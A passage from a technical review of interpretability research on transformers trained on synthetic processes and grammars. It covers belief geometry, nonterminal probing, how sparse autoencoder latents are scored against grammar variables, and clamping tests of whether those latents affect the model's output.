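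When plotted, these activations also form a fractal, but one that differs from the fractal of the exact beliefs. The MLP then stretches some regions and compresses others until the two match. Piotrowski and colleagues don't have a full description of this last step.

They also found that a transformer with a single attention head fails to carry the variable properly when x is above 1/3. In that range, the process is more likely to move to any given other state than to stay put, so an A one step back is evidence against state A, and an A two steps back is evidence for it. The factor 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections have to alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. The single-head transformer learned an incomplete version of the belief geometry and had a higher loss. With two heads, it learned the full geometry because the heads could add vectors pointing in opposite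 directions. A dictionary trained on the single-head model would have looked worse because of the model's incomplete geometry, even if the dictionary itself had no flaw.

The choice of layer therefore affects how well a dictionary scores. Between attention and the MLP, the residual stream holds a running sum of evidence, so a latent that tracked this sum perfectly would still score imperfectly against the exact belief. The same dictionary method might score higher after the MLP without being any better. The end of the network is the natural place to train for Mess3, but it may be the worst place for a variable that matters only later in the string. It is safest to fit the probe at every layer and train the dictionary where the probe does best, or on several layers together if no single layer is good enough.

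### Five beliefs or one

For the product process of three Mess3 factors and two Bloch Walks, the ideal observer can keep either one joint belief with 242 dimensions or five separate beliefs, one per factor, with 10 dimensions in total. Shai and colleagues (2026) tested which of the two representations transformers learn.

A linear probe read all five beliefs accurately from the activations, but this doesn't show that the transformer represents them separately. The probe would also have succeeded with a joint belief, because the probability that one factor is in a given state is a sum of joint probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and counted how many of these directions are needed to cover 95% of the variance. The count should be 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for a joint one,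 whose other dimensions contribute little variance.

Before training, the transformer needed about 100 directions. This number fell sharply early in training and settled at 11. Transformers with 480-dimensional residual streams also tended toward the small encoding, which suggests that lack of space did not force the result in the original transformer, whose 120 dimensions were too few for the whole joint belief.

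To test whether the five beliefs occupied separate parts of the stream, Shai and colleagues varied the outputs of one factor at a time while holding the other four fixed. The dimensions used by each factor added up to 14, but the five factors together used only 12, so they were almost separate but shared some directions. The two main directions of each factor became nearly perpendicular to those of the others, while weaker directions still overlapped.

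The transformer begins separating the factors before its first layer. After training, its token embeddings had about 12 important dimensions. Giving each factor its own space takes 12 dimensions, with two for the three possible outputs of each Mess3 factor and three for the four possible outputs of each Bloch Walk. The model must have learned from how tokens are used which ones share a factor's output.

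Because the planes are nearly perpendicular, a dictionary latent can in principle respond to one factor and not to the other four. If the transformer had learned only the joint encoding, a dictionary could fail to separate the factors because the model had not separated them.

Five separate beliefs lose nothing if the factors are conditionally independent, which means that, given the token, each factor's belief can be updated without looking at the others. In terms of the matrices that update the belief, the condition is

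T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T₅⁽ˣ⁾,

where x is now the token and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the next, as one multiplies the probabilities of independent events. If the joint belief is a product of five beliefs before the token arrives, it is still a product afterwards. The same is true of the variant in which each factor depends on the outputs of the earlier ones, and a transformer trained on it learned separate beliefs too.

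In the noisy variant, a random token replaces the real one with probability ε. This breaks the condition, so a transformer that keeps the five beliefs separate predicts less well than it could. At ε = 0.2, the activations nevertheless shrank to roughly the number of dimensions in the separate encoding and stayed there. At higher noise levels, they also shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, but expanded again as training went on.

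Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in preference for splitting the world into parts. The pattern may instead arise because the separate beliefs account for most of what is predictable, and training often picks up the strongest signals first. The dimension count could also miss information about how the beliefs depend on one another, if that information lies in the remaining 5% of the variance. Recurrent networks showed a similar pattern, though less consistently, so the cause is probably not specific to transformers. Whatever the explanation, an early checkpoint of a noisy process may hold only the five separate beliefs, so scoring its dictionary against the joint belief would be unfair.

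*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to agents that react to each other. Each agent is a small random machine whose outputs are another agent's inputs. In a transformer trained on the outputs of two such agents, linear probes recovered the belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. When agents passed messages around a ring, the number of dimensions grew in proportion to the number of agents, as expected if the beliefs are represented separately.

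Besides probing, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the encoded belief about one agent with the one from a different string, and the transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. This shows that the model uses the encoding, though the method did not work for every process they tried.

In another pair of agents, hiding one agent's actions from the transformer raised the dimension of the exact beliefs from 8 to about 22, because the observer could no longer track the agents separately. The transformers' activations also needed more dimensions in all ten comparisons. Whether there are separate variables to find therefore depends on what the tokens reveal, even when the underlying process is the same.

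### Phrases and brackets

Context-free grammars add another kind of variable, the nonterminal, which is a symbol such as NP that the grammar's rules rewrite and that never appears in the finished string. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested whether transformers infer nonterminals. Their grammars have seven levels, with the root at level 1 and the tokens at level 7, and each symbol turns into two or three symbols on the next level. In the hardest grammars, every level below the root has only three distinct symbols. The strings are hundreds of tokens long, and a short stretch often doesn't reveal which symbol produced it.

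Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small (12 layers, 768 dimensions), then used a linear probe on the last layer to predict each token's ancestor at every level. The probe's accuracy on the hardest grammar, in percent, was as follows.

| Level of the ancestor | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 design | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| Version using relative positions | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
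| Untrained network | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

The loss results agree with the probe results. The standard model's average loss was about 0.0046 per token above the best possible, compared with 0.0004 for the version that encodes the distance between tokens. Even with this small excess loss, the standard model represented the levels near the root clearly less well.

For these scores the probe could read every position in the string. It needed the later positions because the type of a phrase can't be determined at its start. At the last token of a phrase, however, the activations at that position or its immediate neighbours were enough to identify the type accurately. A latent for a nonterminal should therefore be active mainly at the ends of phrases. Scoring it on every token inside the phrase would penalise the dictionary for missing information that isn't available yet.

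The same experiments show why high probe accuracy means little without a baseline. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained the probe to predict whether a phrase ends at a given token. For the largest phrases, just below the root, it was right 99.7% of the time on the standard model and 99.4% on the untrained network. These endings are so rare that always answering "no" is nearly always correct.

A transformer can carry the variables even when its attention weights don't reflect the grammar. Checking the weights, for example to see whether each closing bracket attends to its partner, therefore can't replace the probe. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the ends of phrases attend to the ends of neighbouring phrases, and took this as a sign that the model builds up a parse from smaller pieces. But they also trained a version with fixed attention, which averages the preceding tokens over windows of various lengths.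 Its attention weights can't reflect the grammar, since they are the same for every string, yet it outperformed the standard model on the hard grammars, and the probe recovered level-2 ancestors from it with 93.5% accuracy.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical reason for this in the case of matched brackets. It considers two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the kind and depth of each bracket. For such a model to predict optimally at any length, essentially the only requirement on the second layer is that the contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket cancel, since a completed pair has no effect on what may come next. Even uniform attention can meet this condition. It adds up the contributions of all the brackets, the completed pairs cancel, and the MLP can work out the prediction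 from the remaining record of open brackets.

Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on strings of two kinds of brackets, nested at most four deep. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but their attention patterns differed widely. Across 40 random initializations, the average squared difference between two runs' attention patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Models with attention fixed as uniform were over 99% accurate.

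An attention map that looks nothing like a stack is no evidence that the model lacks one, so the probe has to be applied to the activations. These have to come from the same model that the dictionary will be trained on, because another training run may have found a different solution. Even a model with high accuracy may not have learned an exact stack. Wen and colleagues' models fell well short of the optimum on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. They had learned a solution that worked for the training data, and a dictionary can't be expected to recover a cleaner variable than the model learned.

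### When the deeper levels are learned

Allen-Zhu and Li applied their probes during training and found that the levels nearest the tokens could be decoded first. After 2,500 steps of one run on the standard design, the probe's accuracy was 99.5% for the level-6 ancestor but 68.7% for level 2, about the same as probing an untrained network on the hardest grammar. Level-2 accuracy reached 80.5% after 50,000 steps and was still rising. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) point out in *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* that such work doesn't explain how networks learn a parsing algorithm or how much data they need.

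*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, 2026) measured the timing in a grammar small enough for exact calculation. The root produces two hidden symbols, Z₁ and Z₂, which produce the token pairs X₁ X₂ and X₃ X₄. The transformer predicts X₄ from the first three tokens. X₃ is directly informative because the same rule produces X₃ and X₄. X₁ and X₂ help only through the information they carry about their parent, Z₁. A predictor that uses only X₃ can reach a loss of H(X₄ | X₃), and one that uses all three tokens can reach the lower loss H(X₄ | X₁, X₂, X₃).

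The result depended on how many rules each symbol had. In a dense grammar, where many rules have a fair chance of being used, the loss fell to the first value and plateaued. With a vocabulary of 48 symbols, it took roughly a thousand times as long to reach the second value. The time to learn from the sibling grew in proportion to the vocabulary size V, while the time to learn to use the full context grew as V³. With 64 symbols, the second stage didn't finish within the training budget.

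This plateau looks like the end of training on a loss curve, and only a comparison with the known optimum reveals that the model still has something to learn. A dictionary trained on a checkpoint from the plateau would probably fail when scored on Z₁, however good the method was. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta measured the loss but did not probe the activations, so the model might contain some information about Z₁ that it doesn't use yet. It would be worth running the probe before and after the plateau.

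In a sparse grammar, where each symbol uses only a few rules, there was no plateau. The transformer learned to use all three tokens together in a time that grew only as about √V. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta explain the square root with a simple table of scores, one for each pair of neighbouring tokens. They assume training with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradients. Only one sample in V begins with the first token of a given pair. This divides the average gradient of the pair's score by V but its random variation by only √V, so the score changes √V times more slowly. They give no similar derivation for the V³ time in the dense case.

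Transformers can learn in stages even when each symbol has few rules. Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars also have only a few rules per symbol, and the transformers trained on them still learned the levels near the root last. Those grammars have many more levels and very few symbols on each, which makes the strings highly ambiguous, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

A transformer whose loss has plateaued may need more layers rather than more training. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta trained one-layer and two-layer transformers on identical grammars. At an intermediate sparsity, the two were indistinguishable at first, but only the two-layer model reached the best possible loss, while the one-layer model stalled above it. In the sparse grammar, the second layer made no difference.

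## Training dictionaries on grammar models and matching latents to grammar variables

Menon and colleagues trained transformers on the three small grammars (Dyck-2, Expr and the English fragment) and searched many SAEs for latents that match nesting depth, the counter and the word classes. They found several with high scores, but they don't report a linear probe for any of these variables, so when no latent matches a variable, the model itself may not represent it.

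### The transformers and their dictionaries

Each grammar has its own transformer, with two layers, four attention heads and a 128-dimensional residual stream. More than 99% of the strings each trained model generates are valid. This is a weaker check than comparing the model's loss with the best possible loss, because a model that generated only `( )` would score 100%.

The SAEs take the residual stream between the two layers as input. For Dyck-2, this is a sensible place to look for depth, because the first layer already outputs it in the two-layer models that Wen and colleagues analysed. The type of the last open bracket may not be represented there yet, since it may be computed only in the second layer.

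Menon and colleagues gave their SAEs 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 latents, trained each for 5,000 steps, and enforced sparsity with either an L1 penalty or top-k. They also tried four ways of normalising, which means rescaling vectors to a standard size:

- no normalisation
- normalised inputs
- normalised inputs and decoder directions, plus a "pre-bias", a learned vector that shifts the input before the encoder and shifts the output back after the decoder
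- normalised inputs and reconstructions

### Matching a latent to a variable

Menon and colleagues described their latents by hand, because a language model might not know the grammars. They kept only the SAEs with high reconstruction accuracy, which is the share of valid strings the transformer still generates when the SAE's output replaces its activations. They looked at tokens where a latent fired and tokens where it didn't, and proposed an explanation, guided by the variables they expected to find. Finally, they computed the Pearson correlation between the explanation and the latent's activations:

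r = Σ(zᵢ − z̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √[Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² · Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²]

Here zᵢ is the activation on token i, hᵢ is 1 if the explanation holds there and 0 otherwise, and z̄ and h̄ are their averages. The result is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated latent. Multiplying all the activations by a positive constant doesn't change the result.

As an example, take an invented latent that someone has labelled "depth 2 or more":

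| Token | `(` | `[` | `]` | `[` | `(` | `)` | `]` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation h | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation z | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are z̄ = 0.625 and h̄ = 0.5. The sum in the numerator is 2.5, and the two sums under the root are 3.875 and 2, so r = 2.5 / √7.75 ≈ 0.90. The latent fires on exactly the right tokens, and r is below 1 only because the latent fires twice as strongly on the deepest bracket as on the others.

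But the same latent has a correlation of 0.93 with depth itself, so "rises with depth" describes it slightly better than the label does. A latent that switched on exactly when depth was 2 or more would have a correlation of 1 with the label and 0.87 with depth. A score of about 0.9 is therefore weak evidence for one of two related explanations over the other unless we know both scores. Menon and colleagues give one explanation and one score for each latent.

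The score is easier to interpret for binary latents. Suppose the explanation holds on a share p of tokens, the latent fires on the same share, and a share q of its firings are correct. Then the correlation is r = (q − p)/(1 − p). If p is 30%, a correlation of 0.924 means that about 95% of the firings are correct, and 0.814 means about 87%.

### The latents that matched

Menon and colleagues list ten latents, all from SAEs without normalisation:

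| Explanation | Language | Number of latents in the SAE | Sparsity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more expression due | Expr | 256 | k = 16 | 0.972 |
| Last token | Expr | 1,024 | L1 | 0.984 |
| Verbs | English | 1,024 | k = 128 | 0.964 |
| Adjectives | English | 1,024 | k = 128 | 0.985 |
| Adverbs | English | 1,024 | k = 128 | 0.999 |
| Conjunctions | English | 1,024 | k = 128 | 0.932 |
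| Empty stack of type 0 | Dyck-2 | 1,024 | k = 128 | 0.925 |
| Empty stack of type 1 | Dyck-2 | 1,024 | k = 128 | 0.814 |
| Depth 11 or more | Dyck-2 | 1,024 | k = 128 | 0.924 |
| All brackets at depth 0; first opening and all closing brackets at depth 1 | Dyck-2 | 1,024 | k = 128 | 0.912 |

Eight of the ten come from SAEs with k = 128, which is also the number of dimensions in the residual stream. When an SAE can use as many latents as there are dimensions, the sparsity limit is loose and can do little to single out the right directions. The Expr counter latent comes from an SAE with a much tighter limit, k = 16.

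That latent fires when exactly one more expression is due, and Menon and colleagues take it as strong evidence that the model keeps a counter. The model probably does keep one in some form, but the latent may pick out the value 1 for a simple reason. The counter starts at 1, and each token changes it. An attention head that weights all tokens equally can compute the average change, which is (counter − 1)/t after t tokens. This average is 0 whenever the counter is 1, whereas a counter of 3 gives 0.2 after 10 tokens and 0.05 after 40.

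The average is negative only when the counter is 0, which happens at the last token of the expression. The other Expr latent in the table corresponds to this case. (If "last token" means the marker that ends a string, the latent is trivial.) So the model might detect 0 and 1 easily without having a clean representation of 2, 3 or 4. This is a guess that could be tested by looking at the attention weights and probing for the higher values.

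Menon and colleagues also describe latents that match pairs of brackets in Dyck-2. The values of such a latent fall in a few narrow ranges, and its value at an opening bracket, together with the depth, determines its value at the matching closing bracket. They found these latents mostly at low depths and report no correlation for them.

### Depth in pieces

Menon and colleagues count the Dyck-2 latents as a success because these latents indicate that the model tracks depth somehow. That seems right, but no latent in the table rises with depth over the whole range. One latent covers depths of 11 and above. Another covers depth 0 and part of depth 1, and it mixes depth with whether a bracket opens or closes. No latent in the table covers depths 2 to 10, although the mean depth was 8.3.

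A set of threshold latents could still recover depth if it had one on-off latent for "1 or more", one for "2 or more" and so on, because the number of active latents would equal the depth. Menon and colleagues say the thresholds they found were usually above the mean, which suggests they found more than one, but they don't report a full set.

The fragmentation could come from the model or from the SAE. Suppose the model stores depth along a single direction. A ReLU latent pointing that way stays at zero up to some depth, then increases. If it started at depth 0, it would fire on nearly every token, using up one of the limited number of latents that can be active each time. The SAE needs fewer active latents if the decoder's bias supplies the average depth and latents fire only on unusually deep or shallow tokens. The dictionary would then contain a latent that starts above the mean and others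 near zero, which roughly matches the table. Alternatively, the model may store depth as a few separate signals.

A linear probe on the same activations would help decide between these. If the probe could read depth accurately along one direction, the SAE would be the likelier cause. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses such probes on two-layer transformers trained on 20 kinds of brackets. It doesn't use SAEs, but its list of variables is longer and includes, besides depth, the distance between tokens in the parse tree and the kind of the last open bracket. This last variable determines which closing bracket may come next, yet Menon and colleagues didn't include it among the variables they expected, and no latent in their table matches it.

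The two "empty stack" latents give an idea of how noisy the scores are. The labels presumably mean that no bracket of the given kind is open. Dyck-2 has the same rules for both kinds, so these variables should be about equally easy to recover, but one scores 0.925 and the other 0.814. The first version of the paper doesn't list either latent.

### Word classes, missing and multiplied

According to the paper's text, top-k SAEs contain latents for every word class, but the table lists only verbs, adjectives, adverbs and conjunctions. Noun and pronoun latents may exist but be missing from the table. They could plausibly also be harder to find. Since subject and object nouns have different continuations, a dictionary might have a separate latent for each. If a quarter of all tokens are nouns and half of those are subjects, a perfect "subject noun" latent would have a correlation of only 0.65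 with "noun", and someone searching for nouns might overlook it.

Word class is also an easier target than depth. In this grammar every word belongs to a single class, so the current token is enough to determine it, while depth and the counter require information from the whole string. The adverb latent, at 0.999, is essentially a detector for ten particular words. The SAE had no labels grouping these words, so the model must have given them similar representations. But this latent isn't evidence that a dictionary can find variables that depend on context, such as whether a verb has already appeared, and the table has no latent for that variable.

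Some SAEs also had far too many latents for a word class. When Menon and colleagues added a term to the SAE's loss to encourage latents that affect the output (explained in the next section), they found 15 latents for adjectives, 13 for adverbs and 5 for verbs. The language has only ten adjectives and ten adverbs, so one latent per word would have been fewer. The latents may be near-copies of each other, or each may respond to certain adjectives in certain positions. The class is fragmented only in the second case, and the paper doesn't give the individual firing patterns that would show which case holds.

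Something similar happens in natural language. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) trained a classifier to predict word classes from SAE latents and looked at which latents it relied on. Each class drew on a group of latents. The groups contained 498 latents in total, 12% of which served two or more classes. Classes that readily gain new words, such as nouns, generally needed more latents than closed classes, as one would expect given that there are thousands of nouns with very different meanings. In the English fragment, words have no meanings and each class has only ten interchangeable words, so one latent should be enough to represent a class.

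### How much depends on the settings

The ten latents come from SAEs that passed a filter. The percentages below are reconstruction accuracies, which measure how often SAEs with various settings preserve the model's ability to write valid strings. Each is averaged over all widths and sparsity levels.

| | No normalisation | Inputs | Inputs and decoder, with pre-bias | Inputs and reconstructions |
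|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2, top-k | 49.3 | 50.0 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Expr, top-k | 99.9 | 99.8 | 69.1 | 0.0 |
| English, top-k | 92.5 | 80.8 | 50.1 | 0.4 |
| Dyck-2, L1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Expr, L1 | 33.3 | 0.1 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| English, L1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Normalising the reconstructions ruins every top-k SAE, but normalising only the inputs does little harm. Perhaps the second layer then receives vectors of the wrong length, but Menon and colleagues don't explain the result. The third column changes both the pre-bias and the decoder, so we can't tell which is to blame. The L1 SAEs mostly fail, whatever the normalisation.

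The averages don't show how much results vary between SAEs. For Dyck-2 with top-k, 49% could mean that every SAE preserves about half of the strings, or that half of the SAEs work almost perfectly and the others not at all. In the first case, no setting gives a trustworthy dictionary, while in the second, one only has to choose k well. The Expr result is less ambiguous, because an average of 99.9% leaves almost no room for failures. If it covered just four SAEs, one for each width, none of them could be below 99.5%.

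The 33.3% for L1 on Expr is consistent with a third of the SAEs working perfectly and the rest failing, so part of the trouble with L1 may be that most of the penalties were too strong. Menon and colleagues write that L1 SAEs consistently fail to produce interpretable latents, but the last-token latent in their table comes from an L1 SAE. A fairer comparison would match L1 and top-k SAEs by the average number of active latents.

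Reconstruction accuracy also falls quickly as token errors increase, because a single wrong bracket makes a whole string invalid. If the SAE causes an error on 0.7% of tokens, about half of all 100-token strings remain valid (0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50). If it causes an error on 5%, only 0.6% do. An SAE with a score near zero may therefore preserve most of the information the model uses, and a fairly small difference in reconstruction quality may account for the gap between 50% and 0.6%.

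An SAE can reconstruct well without learning the right latents, as Korznikov and colleagues showed in their test with planted directions. Menon and colleagues found that the reconstruction loss of top-k SAEs on the grammars falls as a power law in the number of latents, but they don't say whether wider SAEs match more of the grammars' variables.

### Word classes as clusters

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, offer an explanation for why the type of SAE matters so much. They argue that each type can isolate a variable only if the model arranges its activations in a suitable shape. They tested this partly on the English fragment. (Ekdeep Singh Lubana is an author of both papers, so the two aren't fully independent.)

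The argument starts from the region of activation space where a latent fires. For a ReLU latent, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of JumpReLU, a variant that sets activations to zero unless they exceed a learned threshold. In a top-k SAE, only the k latents with the highest values fire on each input, and the regions are pyramids with their tips at the origin (or at the pre-bias, if there is one). Such an SAE separates activations by their direction.

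Hindupur and colleagues first demonstrate the problem in two dimensions, with six clusters of points spaced 60° apart around the origin, alternately at distance 1 and distance 3. They score latents by F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of a latent's firings that fall in the cluster and R is the share of the cluster on which it fires. ReLU latents reach an F1 of 1 for a far cluster but at most about 0.5 for a near one.

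A score of 0.5 could come from a latent that points toward a near cluster. The cluster's two far neighbours project further along that direction (3 cos 60° = 1.5) than the cluster itself does, so the latent fires on all three. Its precision is then ⅓ and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × ⅓ / (⅓ + 1) = 0.5.

Top-k has a different weakness, which is that no single k suits every cluster. On artificial clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions, it explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k was larger than the cluster's dimension. A small k therefore doesn't fully capture the high-dimensional clusters, while a large k makes the SAE use more latents than it needs on the low-dimensional ones.

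Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer of width 128 on the English fragment, then trained SAEs with 256 latents on the residual stream between its layers. The activations cluster by word class when plotted along their three directions of greatest variance. The classes differ in how many dimensions they need, and the top-k SAEs required a different k for each class to bring the reconstruction error below 5% of that class's variance. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had lower F1 scores, which peaked at a different sparsity level for each class. In all three types of SAE, some latents were active across several classes.

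Their own design, SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), avoids this. It gives each latent a prototype, a point wᵢ in activation space, and computes

z = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − w₁‖², …, −λ‖x − w_h‖²).

Sparsemax turns a list of numbers into the nearest list that has no negative entries and adds up to 1. Suppose λ is 1 and the squared distances from x to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.6 and 2.0. The inputs to Sparsemax are then −0.2, −0.6 and −2.0, and the activations are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, with the third prototype inactive because it is too far from x. With λ = 3, only the nearest prototype is active, with a value of 1.

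SpaDE's latents respond to nearby points, so their regions can close around a cluster instead of extending forever in one direction. The number of active latents can also vary from token to token, so a class with more dimensions can use more of them. On the English fragment, SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1, and it was the only one of the four dictionary types in which classes did not share latents.

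Hindupur and colleagues gave the other SAEs an advantage in this comparison. For each one, they tried a range of settings and picked the results with the best F1 scores, while for SpaDE they reused the settings that had worked on artificial clusters. But the task suits SpaDE unusually well, because every token belongs to exactly one word class. They acknowledge that they concentrated on mutually exclusive concepts. A bracket has both a kind and a depth, and because SpaDE's activations must add up to 1, its latents for kind and depth would have to share that total. They didn't test SpaDE on Dyck-2 or Expr.

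SpaDE doesn't eliminate fragmentation either. Its prototypes tile the word-class clusters, and its activations vary more with a word's position in the sentence than those of the other SAEs. A class with a perfect F1 has at least one latent that fires on all of it, but other latents may fire on only part of it. A latent that fired on half of the adverbs and nothing else would still have an F1 of 0.67. Hindupur and colleagues list such overly specialised latents as a possible drawback when the SAE is very sparse.

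Their top-k results don't necessarily conflict with the adverb latent that scored 0.999 in a top-k SAE, because the scores measure different things. Suppose a latent has the value 1 on adverbs, which make up 10% of tokens, and 0.01 on another 30%. Its correlation with adverbs is 0.9999, but its F1 is only 0.4 if every activation above zero counts as firing. The cutoff in the two-dimensional experiment was one millionth. A large k allows many faint activations on the wrong words, and these barely affect the correlation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, records details of each study such as the data, the place in the network and how researchers selected latents, because differences in these may explain apparent disagreements. Comparisons of studies on grammar models should also record which score each one used.

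### Selection and missing baselines

In results like these, an explanation may have been written to fit the latent. For example, the explanation of one Dyck-2 latent in the table covers every bracket at depth 0 but only the closing brackets and the first opening bracket at depth 1. Nobody would have listed such a variable beforehand. The correlation of 0.912 between the latent and this explanation shows that the description is fairly accurate, but not that the dictionary has found a variable of the grammar. Scoring the explanation on fresh strings, which are easy to generate here, would guard against chance patterns in the inspected sample, but researchers could still keep adjusting the description until it fits.

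The remedy is to choose the list of variables before looking for matching latents, and to include variables with no good match in the score. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) does this for a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Its list has 192 properties, one for each combination of the 64 squares and their three possible contents (the player's piece, the opponent's or none). The score is the average, over all 192 properties, of the best latent's F1, so a property with no good latent lowers it. A similar list for Dyck-2 could include every depth up to some maximum and both kinds of last open bracket, and the gap between depths 2 and 10 would then affect the score.

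Even this score uses only the best latent for each property, out of 8,192. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a correlation near 0.9, since the highest among 1,024 unrelated latents over 1,000 independent tokens would typically be about 0.1. But the best latents are little evidence about the rest of the dictionary. In the Dyck-2 SAEs with k = 128, up to 128 latents are active on each bracket, and the published list explains at most four of them. By contrast, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with planted directions, matches every latent to its closest true direction and reports the average F1 over all latents, so unexplained latents lower the score.

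Finally, a correlation should be compared with a baseline. The English fragment has only 60 words and the residual stream has 128 dimensions, so even with random word vectors, a linear probe could read out any set of ten words perfectly, whether or not they form a class. For depth, the useful baseline is the highest score that any direction in the same activations can reach. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) proposes comparing SAEs with supervised dictionaries, which are computed using knowledge of the relevant concepts. This would be easy for a grammar, because the correct depth is known at every token. If a supervised direction for "depth 11 or more" also reached only 0.92, the SAE would have done as well as possible, but if it reached 0.99, the SAE would have missed information about depth that was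 in the activations.

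## Testing whether a grammar latent affects what the model writes

The correlations in the last section show when a latent fires, but not whether it affects what the model writes. To find out, Menon and colleagues fixed the value of one latent at a time during generation and looked for changes in the strings. Fixing the Expr counter latent or latents for four word classes had no visible effect, although all of them had correlations above 0.93 with their explanations.

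### How a latent can match a variable and do nothing

Suppose the first layer of a Dyck-2 model writes nesting depth into the residual stream twice, along two perpendicular directions u and v, and the second layer reads only u. A latent that reads and writes along v tracks depth perfectly, but changing its value doesn't change the output. Observing normal runs isn't enough to detect this, because a model whose second layer read v instead of u would have the same activations and produce the same strings.

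*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. On normal inputs, activations vary only in certain combinations (in the example, the amounts along u and v always change together). If an intervention pushes the activations outside those combinations, no statistic from normal runs, including correlations and probe results, can determine the size or even the sign of its effect.

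The theorem allows the model to be almost any smooth function, so we can't infer from it how often the problem arises in practice. Guo and colleagues therefore set single latents to zero in several language models. When this had any effect, a regression of the output on the latent's activation predicted the right direction of change only 17–35% of the time. This is worse than a coin toss, probably in part because the regression used only the last token and so predicted no change for latents that fired earlier. The quantity Δᵀ∇F predicted the right direction in 91–97% of cases. Here Δ is the change that the intervention makes to the activations, and ∇F is the gradient of the output with respect to them.

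A variable can also be present at a position without later positions reading it from there. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to find the digit of a number N that multiplies Bᴰ when N is written in base B, which is ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B. At the position of the token for D, a linear probe recovered the intermediate quotient N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96. Darade and Thorat then replaced the vectors that the output positions read from that position with those from another prompt. When the other prompt differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed, even though N/Bᴰ was different. When it differed only in D, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.8% of the time. The output positions were therefore reading D from that position, not the quotient. Linear probes could also recover the quotient fairly well from untrained networks, so its presence was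 partly a by-product of how transformers mix their inputs.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, describes another way a match can be misleading. Bal trained a top-k SAE on a toy model that stored 22 known quantities in 8 dimensions. Every quantity had a latent with a matching direction, but two of these latents never fired when their quantity was present, despite cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998 (1 means identical directions). In both cases, the toy model stored two quantities in opposite directions and the SAE used one latent for both. Latents can't be negative, so the latent fired for only one of them. This can't have happened to Menon and colleagues' latents, which they chose by when they fired. However, forcing Bal's latents to negative values did change the quantities for which they never fired, so an intervention should try negative values too.

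### Clamping one latent

When Menon and colleagues intervene, the second layer receives the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, as it does when they measure reconstruction accuracy.

They first find v_max, the largest absolute value that the chosen latent reaches on 1,280 strings. Then they pick eleven evenly spaced values,

vᵢ = −v_max + (i/5) v_max, for i = 0, 1, …, 10.

The model writes strings from scratch for each value vᵢ. At every token, the researchers set the chosen latent to vᵢ, leave the other latents unchanged, and let the second layer predict the next token from the result. At 0, the latent is off throughout the string. At v_max, it is always on, so an adjective latent, for example, is active as if every word were an adjective.

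The predictions to test come from the grammar. The model learned only to predict the next token, so a latent for adjectives should control what comes after an adjective. Only a noun can follow an adjective, so increasing the latent's activation should produce more nouns. A verb can't follow a verb, so increasing a verb latent's activation should make verbs rarer. Only a conjunction, another adverb or the end of the sentence can follow an adverb, so increasing an adverb latent's activation should make these more likely.

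When Menon and colleagues clamped the adjective latent at eleven different values, the shares of the six word classes and the share of grammatical sentences stayed essentially the same. The latents for verbs, adverbs and conjunctions gave similar results.

For Expr, they gave the model unfinished strings and clamped the counter latent, which normally fires when exactly one more expression is due, to −v_max, 0 and v_max. They expected a high value to make the model write just one more expression, and a low value to make it write more than one or stop at once. They weren't sure of the latent's direction, so the two effects could also be swapped. The four prompts they list needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model wrote exactly that many under all three clamps.

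### What the null results exclude

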